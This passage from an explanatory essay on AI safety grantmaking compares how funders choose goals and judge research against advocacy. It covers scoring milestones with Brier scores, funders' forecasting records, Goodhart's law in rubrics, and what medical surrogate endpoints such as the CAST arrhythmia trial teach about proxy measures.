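| Safeguards | Making the worst outcomes less likely | Ways to supervise AI systems, security against theft, company safety policies, technical standards, legislation |
| Capacity | Having enough skilled people and strong institutions | Fellowships, career advice, courses, conferences |

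Visibility is the easiest of the three to defend when a funder isn't sure which policies are right, because a reassuring result can be as useful as an alarming one. Berger and Oehlsen point to two papers from groups they had funded. In one, researchers found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. In the other, the research organisation RAND found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. The conditions differed, but the results point in opposite directions. A government deciding how strictly to control these models should want both results, though tests lower the risk only if somebody acts on what they show.

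Funders need to be more confident about which direction is right when they support safeguards, especially laws. Berger and Oehlsen want rules proportionate to the danger and are usually sceptical of regulation that would do little to reduce the worst risks. Building capacity leaves the most options open, since a trained researcher can work towards almost any goal, including a harmful one.

The headings are too broad to serve as intermediate goals. Nearly every AI safety project fits under at least one of them, and a funder could hardly tell when it had achieved "visibility". The headings help Coefficient organise a portfolio, but choosing between a test, a law and a fellowship requires a more specific argument.

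Coefficient Giving's recent grants are a better guide to its current priorities. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. The largest commitments went to technical safeguards, including the $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Toward the goal of visibility, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three years. Coefficient has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

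Funders are hurrying largely because they believe transformative AI could arrive within a few years. One team now works only on that scenario, while the others hedge across faster and slower forecasts. These forecasts affect which goals funders choose as well as how fast they move, because a doctoral programme that produces its first graduates in 2032 could be an excellent investment on a slower forecast but nearly worthless on a faster one.

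The main shortage used to be of good grants, and now it is of people to assess them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. To go faster, Coefficient now typically requires active approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient is giving out this money because its staff are finding many more projects they believe in. That is evidence about their beliefs, and to some extent about the field, but the veterans' old disagreements about goals could persist.

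### What funders look for in a proposal

Funders without a fixed list of goals can say how they will judge an argument for a goal, as Coefficient did in its AI governance call. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes how Longview investigates grants. *Our grantmaking process* does the same for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), whose team had earlier made grants through the Long-Term Future Fund.

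| | Coefficient Giving | Longview Philanthropy | ARM Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to lower risk | A plausible strategy that justifies the planned activities | The key premises, the biggest effects, and what would happen without the grant | A clear theory of change, though a vaguer case can succeed |
| People | Track record and strategic judgement | Strengths, weaknesses and competence of the key people | Track record, or other signs of promise |
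| Money | A reasonable budget at a suitable scale | Cost-effectiveness | What extra money would add, and what the grant would teach |
| Possible harm | Applicants should identify the main risks and rank them | Staff write out the best case against the grant | Staff screen out grants with large downside risks |
| Decision | An overall judgement | At least two staff members must find the grant exceptional | The average score, from −5 to +5, must pass a threshold of about 2.5 to 3 |

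All three funders want an argument that connects the work to the risk, and none publishes a formula for weighing its criteria. Some applicants would prefer detailed scoring rubrics.

Longview Philanthropy puts the most emphasis on what a donor can check later. Its recommendations include numerical predictions about a grant's results and a plan for following up on them. ARM Fund gives unusual weight to learning. It cites its team's early support for Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. Other funders doubted at the time that such work was worthwhile, but the team wanted to find out whether videos could be effective. It now counts the grant among its better ones.

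The ARM Fund is also the clearest about what counts as harm. It is particularly concerned about work that could significantly speed up AI progress, and about "safety-washing", which makes a dangerous system look safe. In 2021, Muehlhauser's veterans disagreed about faster progress. One funder might approve a project to make AI systems more reliable, which companies could then sell more widely, while another rejects it solely because they differ on whether faster progress is harmful.

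Jaan Tallinn, the original donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, comes much closer to naming his goals. Manifund lists the restrictions on AI he would like to see, which include certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He shares the choice of grants with recommenders. In the fund's 2026 main round, six of them share the largest track, and two groups of three focus on freedom and fairness. A published list saves applicants a good deal of guessing. But if some of the items would do harm, the list will also attract proposals for harmful work, and the recommenders are the main protection against funding it.

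### Research or advocacy

Funders should pay for more research if the right goals are still unknown, but advocacy makes more sense if the goals are known and governments are ignoring them. The director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argued in 2025 that funders were spending far too little on advocacy relative to research. The director counted about 203 full-time researchers in US AI governance and 56 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one, or nearly three to one after allowing for researchers who do some advocacy. The count relied on snap judgements from public profiles, and the director had an interest in the result because most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund the group.

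The director's main argument was that policy research helps mostly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are to use it. With 56 equally effective advocates, one more adds about 1.8% to their combined effect, so a new researcher would have to make all 56 at least that much more effective to do as much good. With 200 advocates, a 0.5% improvement would be enough.

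The arithmetic is right as long as the advocates are pushing for something good. If a researcher finds that a popular proposal would raise the risk, the best response might be for its advocates to stop, so the finding does more than make them a few per cent more effective. The case for advocacy therefore depends on whether people in the field already know what to advocate.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* supports its claim by pointing out that companies and governments neglect measures that experts have recommended for years, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the United States encourages but does not require. The rating group SaferAI gives its highest safety score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that combined every developer's best practices would score 59%. The 24-point gap supports the paper's claim, because closing it would take no new ideas. The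 other 41 points would need measures that no company has adopted, perhaps because nobody has insisted on them or because nobody knows how to do them well.

The author also finds that very few people are making the case. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned a takeover, although about 7% raised loss of control in some form. In 2023, 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI were with industry and 12 with civil society. The author would change the ratio from 3.6 researchers per advocate to equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher.

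It is less clear how much the extra advocates would achieve. The essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best-tested methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The author concludes that policymakers need to hear the message many times from independent people, and that funders should stop rejecting groups for repeating each other's work. A sceptical funder could instead conclude from the same result that advocacy achieves little.

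Advocacy can also backfire. The policy writer Dean Ball worries that early legislation would lock in bad rules. The author replies that the disagreement depends on the probability of catastrophe, and that if the odds of a takeover are about even, doing nothing is far more dangerous. But a high risk also makes a bad law more harmful, so the probability alone does not settle whether a given law would help. The author seems to accept some of this, and would like funders to support research that could prove the essay wrong.

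Funders also have practical reasons for caution. Open Philanthropy told the Center for AI Policy that it set an especially high bar for lobbying organisations, partly because donations to them get less favourable tax treatment. It also doubted the center's political skills. A funder could therefore agree that the field needs more advocates and still turn down a particular group.

The CeSIA essay proposes measuring success by the number of "minds moved", on a scale from hearing that serious people are worried to championing safety even when it does them some political harm. By the author's count, 40 current members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. About three have reached the top of the scale.

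## How milestones are fixed in advance, scored and gamed

A funder learns little from a count such as "minds moved" unless somebody decided beforehand what number would be a success. The head of Ultra Philanthropy, a firm that advises large donors, gave an example in August 2026. A grantee had sent one of the firm's clients a glowing report on a project that had made 20 policy recommendations. The grantee added only when questioned that policymakers had acted on just four of them (20%), even in part. The client couldn't tell whether that was a good result because it had never asked for the figure or said what it should be.

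### Agreeing the terms

The adviser's remedy is a short written agreement, made before the donor sends any money. With one addition, it works like this:

1. The donor and the grantee write down a handful of outcomes, each with a date.
2. The grantee puts a probability on each one.
3. They name the person who will decide whether each outcome happened, and the evidence that person will use.
4. Once a year, that person scores every milestone on the list, including the failures.
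5. The donor takes the scores into account when deciding what to fund next.

The added step is to name a judge, because otherwise the grantee or the donor's staff will end up assessing their own work. The adviser estimates the whole exercise takes a grantee about half a day.

A donor who sets targets after paying has little leverage, and may be unfair to a grantee who planned around different ones. The list of targets has to stay complete because a group with many possible successes will nearly always have one to report. A group pursuing ten independent goals, each with a 15% chance of success, has an 80% chance of reaching at least one. A donor who hears only about that success learns almost nothing, and needs the results for all ten goals to see whether the group did better or worse than it expected.

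Estimating each milestone's probability helps the donor spot both overselling and excessive caution. Fundraisers like to offer impressive goals, which the staff who would do the work may think much less likely to be met. Other grantees promise only what they are sure to deliver, so if every milestone has a 95% chance, the donor should ask whether any of them matters. A hits-based funder can accept one success in eight, as long as both sides expected about that rate.

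The adviser's firm drew up a plan of this kind with a climate advocacy group in 2025. It included these goals in the US Congress and federal government:

| Goal | Stated chance |
|---|---|
| Protect subsidies for the Energy Department's loan office | 25% |
| Keep tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029, with "viable" limits on foreign involvement | 60% |
| Pass the PROVE IT Act, on the emissions intensity of goods, by the end of the 2025–26 Congress | House 20%, Senate 30% |
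| Pass an energy act with "meaningful regulatory reform" in 2027 | House 15%, Senate 30% |
| Pass a bipartisan bill to speed up permits by the end of the 2025–26 Congress | 65% |
| If that fails, lay the groundwork for passing a slim or full version in the next Congress | 75%, if Democrats control the House |

Most of these goals depend on what Congress does, so the donor will learn more from them than from a target of 50 meetings with lawmakers, which the group could have arranged whether or not anybody listened. But some would be hard to score as worded. Almost any activity could count as laying groundwork, and two people could easily disagree about which reforms are meaningful.

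The separate figures for the House and the Senate also leave out the most important number, the chance that a bill passes both chambers, as it must to become law. If the PROVE IT Act has a 20% chance in one chamber and a 30% chance in the other, its chance of passing both is 6% if the votes are independent, and could be anything from zero to 20% if they aren't.

The plan also doesn't estimate how likely each result would be without the group's work, so the scores will not measure how much difference the group made. The adviser accepts that credit is hard to assign in policy work and suggests looking for signs of influence. A bill may copy a grantee's wording, a lawmaker may acknowledge a conversation, and congressional staff will sometimes say on the phone how much a group mattered.

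The adviser thinks AI governance needs this discipline more than any other field. Future Matters, a think tank in Berlin, found that 13 of 22 major donors who had chosen their careers so they could give money away could not tell whether AI governance work achieved anything. The 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies. Future Matters attributed this to the work itself, which is hard for outsiders to judge. The adviser blames donors for not asking, and points out that they most closely monitor malaria nets, which they already know the most about.

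The adviser has a financial interest here, because the firm sells this kind of monitoring and the adviser tells anyone giving over $1 million a year to hire such help. Some of the advice also seems too strict. It treats a grantee's refusal to set clear targets as a serious warning sign, but a lobbying group may have good reasons to refuse, because politicians dislike others taking credit for their bills. Keeping the agreement private would solve most of that problem. The adviser concedes that agreeing on targets doesn't resolve sign uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether an outcome is good or bad. If reasonable people disagree about whether slowing AI development is good, monitoring will only show whether a grantee has slowed it.

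### Writing a milestone that can fail

Vague wording has made many forecasts hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old predictions about the decades up to 2000 that he could check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't define "reliable". A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 turned out to be wrong, but it was much better worded because anyone could check it against the actual level.

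Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1967 a forecaster predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over by 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the actual number, but they gave different figures, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

In an invented example, a funder gives a grant to a group that designs safety tests for outside auditors of AI models. The group's first draft of a milestone might be "The project will strengthen third-party auditing of frontier AI." The group could not miss this milestone, because it could cite any paper, meeting or friendly email from a developer as evidence that auditing had become stronger.

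The milestone "The project will publish an audit protocol by 30 June 2027" can be missed, but it describes an output, so it would test the group's competence but not whether anyone wants the protocol.

"A leading AI developer will adopt the protocol by the end of 2027" is an outcome and a more useful milestone, but "leading" and "adopt" are vague. The grantee could report success if a small company announced its support for the protocol but never ran a test.

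A version with less room for argument would be:

> By 31 December 2027, Anthropic, Google or OpenAI will have published results from the protocol for a new model, and an outside organisation will have run the tests before the model's release. An auditing expert with no ties to the project will decide from public documents, by 31 January 2028, whether the milestone was met. If the documents do not settle the question, the milestone counts as failed. The probability of success is 25%.

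A milestone this precise can fail even when the grant has worked, for example if a developer runs the tests privately and fixes a serious fault. If a developer delayed a model because of the results, that would be stronger evidence for the theory of change, but companies seldom publish their reasons for a delay, so the judge might never be able to score it.

A funder can forecast a vaguer but more important question by asking a trusted person to judge the outcome. Open Philanthropy once recorded a 75% chance that a particular expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. That forecast can be proved wrong, but the result depends on how good the expert's judgement is. Muehlhauser warns that using human judges to settle vague forecasts can be prohibitively expensive, so a funder would have to save this method for its most important questions.

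### The Brier score

Once the deadline has passed, the judge marks each milestone 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between these results and the stated probabilities. With n milestones, where f is the forecast and o is the result:

Brier score = [(f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (fₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Lower is better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose the audit group's agreement had four milestones:

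| Milestone | Forecast | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the protocol by 30 June 2027 | 90% | Happened | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| Hire two engineers by 30 September 2027 | 80% | Did not happen | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| The EU's AI Office recommends the protocol by 31 December 2027 | 40% | Happened | 0.6² = 0.36 |
| A major developer publishes results from it by 31 December 2027 | 25% | Did not happen | 0.25² = 0.0625 |

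The four squared differences add up to 1.0725, so the Brier score is 0.268. The group would have scored slightly better by answering 50% to everything. Most of the error came from its confidence about hiring. If it had put the chance of hiring the engineers at 60%, its score would have been 0.198.

The score measures only forecasting accuracy. The AI Office's recommendation may be the grant's best result, but it hurt the group's score more than the failure to win over a developer did, because the group had thought the recommendation unlikely.

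Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected Brier score, where lower is better. If the group correctly believes a milestone has a 70% chance, an honest forecast will score 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 90% will score 0.25. But the group can improve its score by choosing easier milestones. Honest forecasts of events with a 95% chance score about 0.05 on average, compared with 0.21 for events with a 30% chance. A donor who rewarded grantees for low scores would soon receive many safe, uninteresting plans.

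Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance will happen. Four milestones are too few to judge calibration, because one lucky or unlucky result changes the success rate by 25 percentage points. A large funder can get a larger sample by combining the predictions from hundreds of grants.

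### The funders' records

According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the funder began recording numerical predictions about its grants in early 2016. Staff who investigate a grant can add predictions, usually three to eight, to their write-up and later mark them true or false. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the results across all the funder's causes, from hen welfare to vaccines. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them.

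The Brier score was 0.217, a modest improvement on 0.25. About half of the predictions came true, so answering 50% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated and completely uninformative. Forecasters also need what statisticians call resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Prieto breaks the score into three parts:

0.217 = 0.250 (uncertainty) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.004 (miscalibration)

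The staff's forecasts were very well calibrated, but their resolution was low, at about 15% of the possible maximum. Staff had a good sense of how much they didn't know, but they were not very good at telling which milestones grantees would reach. Muehlhauser explained that people can become calibrated through reflection and practice, while resolution takes research, and staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

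Staff did worst on events they thought almost certain to happen. They gave eight events a chance above 90%, and only slightly more than half came true, which implies about five. If each had really had a 90% chance, five or fewer would have come true only about 4% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. Of the events staff gave a chance of 10% or less, 12% happened, when staff had expected 6%. After a reader noted that several groups of confident forecasts erred in the same direction, Open Philanthropy ran further checks, which also pointed to mild overconfidence.

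The investigators mostly scored their own predictions, because they were usually the funder's main contact with the grantee and knew what had happened. They could have chosen easy questions or given themselves the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without noticing. Suppose they had wrongly marked as true 50 predictions to which they had given a 75% chance, which is fewer than 7% of the predictions scored. Correcting those errors would raise the Brier score to about 0.25 and remove the whole advantage over always guessing the same probability. There is no evidence that they made that many mistakes.

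Another 487 predictions were overdue, often because staff waited to score them until a grant came up for renewal. Some of the published examples would reveal little about a theory of change even if staff scored them perfectly. One was a 60% chance that a grantee would hire analysts and support staff within three months. Another was an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, an outcome that depends partly on the person making the prediction.

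Only 2% of the predictions were about something going wrong. That is a serious gap for AI policy grants, where a funder may worry as much about doing harm as about achieving nothing. A prediction such as "10% chance that this campaign makes AI safety a partisan issue by 2028" would need careful wording, but a funder who never writes down such predictions will have no record to check if the harm occurs.

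In a 2022 talk, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, Prieto reported that the predictions did not seem to be getting more accurate over time, although improving accuracy was one of the main reasons for making them. Some colleagues saw little value in the exercise because it had little connection with decisions. Outside judges would reduce bias in the scoring, but much of the information was confidential, outsiders would need a great deal of background, and demanding questions might damage relationships with grantees. Prieto suggested that staff might do better to spend less time on individual grants and more on broad strategic questions.

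The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still uses predictions to test its grantmakers' judgement, but its description of the practice includes no newer accuracy figures. In March 2026 it closed a separate fund for forecasting research, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) provides a more recent record, from global health. It covers 660 forecasts made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had results. The errors were similar, with likely events happening slightly less often than staff had predicted and unlikely ones slightly more often. Events that staff gave a 10–20% chance had an average forecast of 17%, and 25% of them happened.

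In January 2022, GiveWell staff gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 they would estimate a water-treatment programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. They did not have enough new data by then to update the estimate, so they could not score the forecast. GiveWell concluded that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. AI safety funders should expect the same problem, particularly when a milestone depends on a regulator's schedule.

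Among AI safety funders, Longview Philanthropy promises donors the most follow-up. Staff check in with grantees and ask how the results compare with expectations, whether the grant changed their view of that kind of work, and whether they would make it again. Longview's follow-up was less consistent in 2023. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) found that forecasts were optional and that Longview checked its record only when it renewed a grant. Townsend worked for Giving What We Can, which had started the fund, and he relied on a limited selection of grants. For one older grant, he compared Longview's forecasts with public information himself and found that the grantee had met or beaten them.

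Checking predictions only for renewed grants can make a funder's forecasting look much better than it is. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants, with one prediction for each at 80% confidence, and 12 predictions come true. It renews ten of the 12 grants whose predictions came true and two of the other eight. A review of the renewed grants will find that ten out of 12 predictions came true, or 83%, so staff will seem well calibrated even though only 60% of all their predictions came true.

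### Rubrics and Goodhart's law

Funders could also fix their standards before choosing grantees by publishing a rubric for applications. The director of the Center for AI Policy argued for this in 2025, after the center, which had run on about $2 million, failed to win enough support from the main AI safety funders and had to shut down. None of the funders' rejections included a score or a benchmark. Open Philanthropy gave reasons, Longview wrote only that it had better opportunities, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard letter. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

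The director wanted to know what the center should have achieved for $2 million: how many bills edited, citations in the press, and meetings with congressional officials. The director might have turned down the job or changed the plan if given those figures in 2023.

The director had spent five years managing grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. In those competitions, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to two for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored anything that staff could not count, and the organisers published the results. The director would let AI safety funders overrule such a score, as long as they wrote down why.

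This is a good argument for telling applicants more, but it doesn't show that the funders were wrong about the center. A rubric might have turned Open Philanthropy's doubts about the center's political skills into two points out of five, which would be easier to compare with other applicants' scores but no easier to verify. Written weights can also be bad. The director criticises a disability charity's rubric for giving five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that a project is needed. The director sees this as a reason to publish weights, because outsiders can only correct the ones they can see.

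Grantmakers' main objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. One grantmaker told the director that if funders counted congressional meetings, groups would arrange hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. The director replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding factors until cheating was harder than doing the work. Restaurants, for example, know what is on the food inspector's checklist, but the easiest way to pass is still to clean the kitchen.

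Restaurant inspections and shelters are weaker comparisons for AI safety grants than they seem. A clean kitchen makes food safer, so a restaurant that works only for the inspector still protects its customers. Likewise, a shelter that finds a clever way to put more people in decent beds has done what its funder wanted. But a meeting with a congressional aide is several uncertain steps from a law, and further still from a lower risk of catastrophe, so a group can get very good at meetings without reducing the risk. Scoring the quality of meetings would also bring back the personal judgement that the rubric was meant to limit. Rubrics should therefore work best for things that are valuable in themselves or easy to verify, such as sound accounts or a finished dataset, and worst for political influence.

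Keeping the criteria secret doesn't remove the problem either, because applicants will guess at them and may put their effort into impressing people the funder trusts. The same problem can arise among funders' staff. Prieto was "very scared" of Goodhart's law at Open Philanthropy because investigators both chose and scored their own predictions.

Grantmakers also defend diversity of judgement. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told the director that the fund had no universal criteria because it deliberately employed people with different principles. The manager doubted that any working fund had formal criteria, but the director disproved this with published rubrics from several foundations. The argument for variety is still reasonable, because specialists in the field can't agree on which goals are good. A single rubric would apply the same opinions, and any mistakes in them, to every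 application.

At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Others could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold had been between 2.0 and 2.5, but by 2023 a shortage of money had pushed it up to 2.9. The fund estimated that it would need about $5 million for six months of grants at a threshold of 2.5, and $7.5 million at 2.0.

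The score had no fixed components, so applicants could not work out how to earn a higher one. Managers mainly judged whether a grant would clear the threshold, and they scored carefully only near it. A grant that scored 4 was not necessarily twice as valuable as one that scored 2. Unlike a forecast, a score could not be proved wrong by later events.

Averaging also works against some of the variety that the managers valued. Four scores of 3 would pass a threshold of 2.9, while scores of 5, 5, 1 and 0 would average 2.75 and fail, though the second project looks more like a potential hit. A single −5 would also make a project fail even if three other managers had each given it a 5, but that is useful protection if the dissenter has spotted a real danger.

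One of the fund's managers once proposed comparing projects by the number of "micro-dooms" they would prevent, where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The invented campaign for an AI law, which lowered the risk by about 0.01 percentage points, would prevent about 100. The manager later gave up the idea because the estimates were too hard to get right. The director thought that even a rough order-of-magnitude estimate would help, and that if funders couldn't make one, they had little basis for choosing between individual grants.

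Formal scoring is a much heavier burden for some funders than for others. The director estimated that about half a per cent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance budget, or $600,000 a year, would pay for two people to write and explain rubrics. The Long-Term Future Fund had part-time managers, who received 878 applications and made 263 grants averaging $34,600 in the year to March 2023. Two hours of written feedback on every application would have taken 1,756 hours, about a year's work for one person. Publishing a page of criteria would have taken far less time, because the fund would have had to write it only once.

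Another of the fund's managers rejected rubrics altogether, comparing the job to venture capital. This manager thought that a rubric would encourage applicants to chase prestige, and that a grantmaker learns more by making concrete predictions about each project and checking them. This is a good answer to Goodhart's law, since applicants can't easily aim at a prediction they haven't seen. But it works only if the grantmaker writes the predictions down. A colleague said in the same discussion that managers sometimes noted informally what would convince them a grant had been a good idea, but that the fund had no formal process for making scorable forecasts.

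## How medicine tests whether a proxy predicts the real outcome

A funder can write down every prediction and score it honestly without learning whether its milestones are related to the risk. Doctors face a similar problem with surrogates such as blood pressure or tumour size, which they can measure years before they know whether a patient will live longer. But patients eventually recover or die, so medical researchers can check which surrogates predicted those outcomes. The best-known of these checks was stopped early, in 1989, because the treatment was killing patients.

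### The arrhythmia trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have them often are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and many prescribed them believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether it did. According to the registry record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinical centres began assigning patients to treatments in June 1987. Doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to see whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Only patients who responded went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

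In April 1989 the trial stopped two of its three drugs, encainide and flecainide. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for those two, after an average of ten months: 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. The deaths break down by cause as follows:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
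| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

If the drug group had died at the placebo group's rate, it would have had about 26 deaths instead of 63. The drugs could suppress the extra heartbeats, since the trial had admitted only patients who responded to them. But the theory that suppressing those beats would prevent deaths was wrong, and the largest excess was in the kind of death the drugs were supposed to prevent.

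Non-fatal events such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so they did not reveal the danger either. Without a placebo group, doctors would have seen about one in 12 patients die within ten months, and could easily have blamed the deaths on the original heart attacks.

### Prentice's criteria

In the same month that the trial stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the final outcome. Write T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the final outcome. In simplified form, Prentice's criteria are:

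1. The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
2. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment adds nothing to the prediction: P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).
3. The treatment's effect on the surrogate changes the average risk, so one patient's gain doesn't exactly cancel another's loss.

The second criterion is the hardest to meet, because the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. An invented example compares a placebo with two drugs that suppress extra heartbeats equally well:

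| | Patients with suppressed beats | Deaths among them | Deaths among the rest | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 20% | 4% | 10% | 8.8% |
| Safe drug | 80% | 4% | 10% | 5.2% |
| Harmful drug | 80% | 9% | 15% | 10.2% |

The safe drug meets the criterion because patients with the same heartbeats have the same death rate whether they take the drug or the placebo. The harmful drug fails because it adds five percentage points to everyone's risk through another effect. But even among people taking the harmful drug, 9% of those with suppressed beats die, compared with 15% of the rest. A doctor who saw only these patients might conclude that suppression was protecting them and raise the dose.

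Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Smoking might be a good surrogate for lung cancer when comparing two educational programmes, but not when testing a pill meant to prevent cancer in people who smoke. Likewise, a milestone that predicts the results of one kind of AI safety grant may be useless for another.

Few surrogates can pass the second criterion. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Passing doesn't prove that the surrogate causes the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's model leaves out causes that affect both the surrogate and the outcome.

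### How a surrogate misleads

The causal diagrams below show these failures, with numbers giving deaths per 100 patients. The last diagram uses the numbers for the harmful drug in the example, and the third shows a less dangerous drug.

```
A reliable surrogate

  treatment ---> surrogate ---> outcome

A surrogate off the causal path

  treatment ---> surrogate <--- common cause ---> outcome

A harmful second path (1.6 fewer deaths in total)

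  treatment ---> surrogate --- 3.6 fewer deaths ---> outcome
      |                                                 ^
      +---------------- 2 more deaths ------------------+

The surrogate paradox (1.4 more deaths in total)

  treatment ---> surrogate --- 3.6 fewer deaths ---> outcome
      |                                                 ^
      +---------------- 5 more deaths ------------------+
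```

Stained fingers are a surrogate for lung cancer that is not on the causal path. Smokers are more likely to have stained fingers and to get lung cancer, but scrubbing off the stains does not prevent cancer. A surrogate can also exaggerate a treatment's benefit if the treatment does harm through a second path that the surrogate doesn't capture. In the surrogate paradox, the treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

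The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele has described three ways for the paradox to arise. The surrogate and the outcome may share a common cause, or the treatment may also affect the outcome by a second, harmful path. The third way is that the treatment improves the surrogate in some people, while the surrogate affects the outcome only in others. Suppose a campaign persuades five cautious AI developers to adopt a safety test, but the test would prevent accidents only at five careless developers, whom the campaign fails to persuade. The campaign increases adoption, and adoption would prevent accidents on average across all ten, but the campaign prevents none. If it also did even slight harm by another route, its overall effect would be negative.

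### From patients to trials

A surrogate can predict very well which patients will survive without predicting which treatments will help them. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Some patients who take drugs before surgery have no detectable cancer left by the time of the operation, which doctors call a pathological complete response. Across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of those without one, which made complete response look like an excellent surrogate.

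To test a surrogate properly, researchers compare whole trials. They plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate along one axis and its effect on the final outcome along the other. They calculate R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that effects on the surrogate explain. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction. For complete response it was 0.03, so drugs that produced many more complete responses did not predictably keep patients free of cancer for longer.

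A surrogate can also pass this test. In HER2-positive early breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues examined disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. They used eight trials with 21,480 patients and, after excluding one outlier, found an R² of 0.85 with overall survival. About 20% of these patients relapse or die within six years, but it takes about 13 years for 20% to die, so using this surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

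Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can correlate with the outcome among patients but fail to predict treatment effects across trials. The first is that something else may cause both the surrogate and the outcome, and the second is that the treatment may affect the outcome without going through the surrogate. The third, which they consider arguably the most important, is that doctors react to the surrogate. A patient without a complete response may get more aggressive treatment after surgery. If that treatment works, two drugs with very different response rates could lead to the same survival rate. In AI safety, a developer might similarly add safeguards after a bad test result or drop them after a good one.

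A surrogate can also stop predicting the real outcome. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time before the disease worsened used to predict survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 in ten trials. Doctors then had few drugs to offer after the first treatment failed. Later treatments have since improved, and a newer analysis of 22 trials found an R² of only 0.46. AI safety funders should expect their surrogates to fail sooner, because AI systems change much faster than cancer treatments.

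But even a valid surrogate will sometimes improve in a trial that shows no clear change in deaths, so one such trial doesn't refute it. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026) simulated cancer-screening trials and found that they had, on average, a 76% chance of detecting an effect on advanced cancer but only a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths, because deaths were rarer.

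### The surrogate threshold effect

An R² of 0.6 is hard to act on because there is no obvious rule for how high R² should be. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that the statisticians Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect partly for this reason. This effect is the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would let researchers predict with reasonable confidence at least some improvement in the final outcome.

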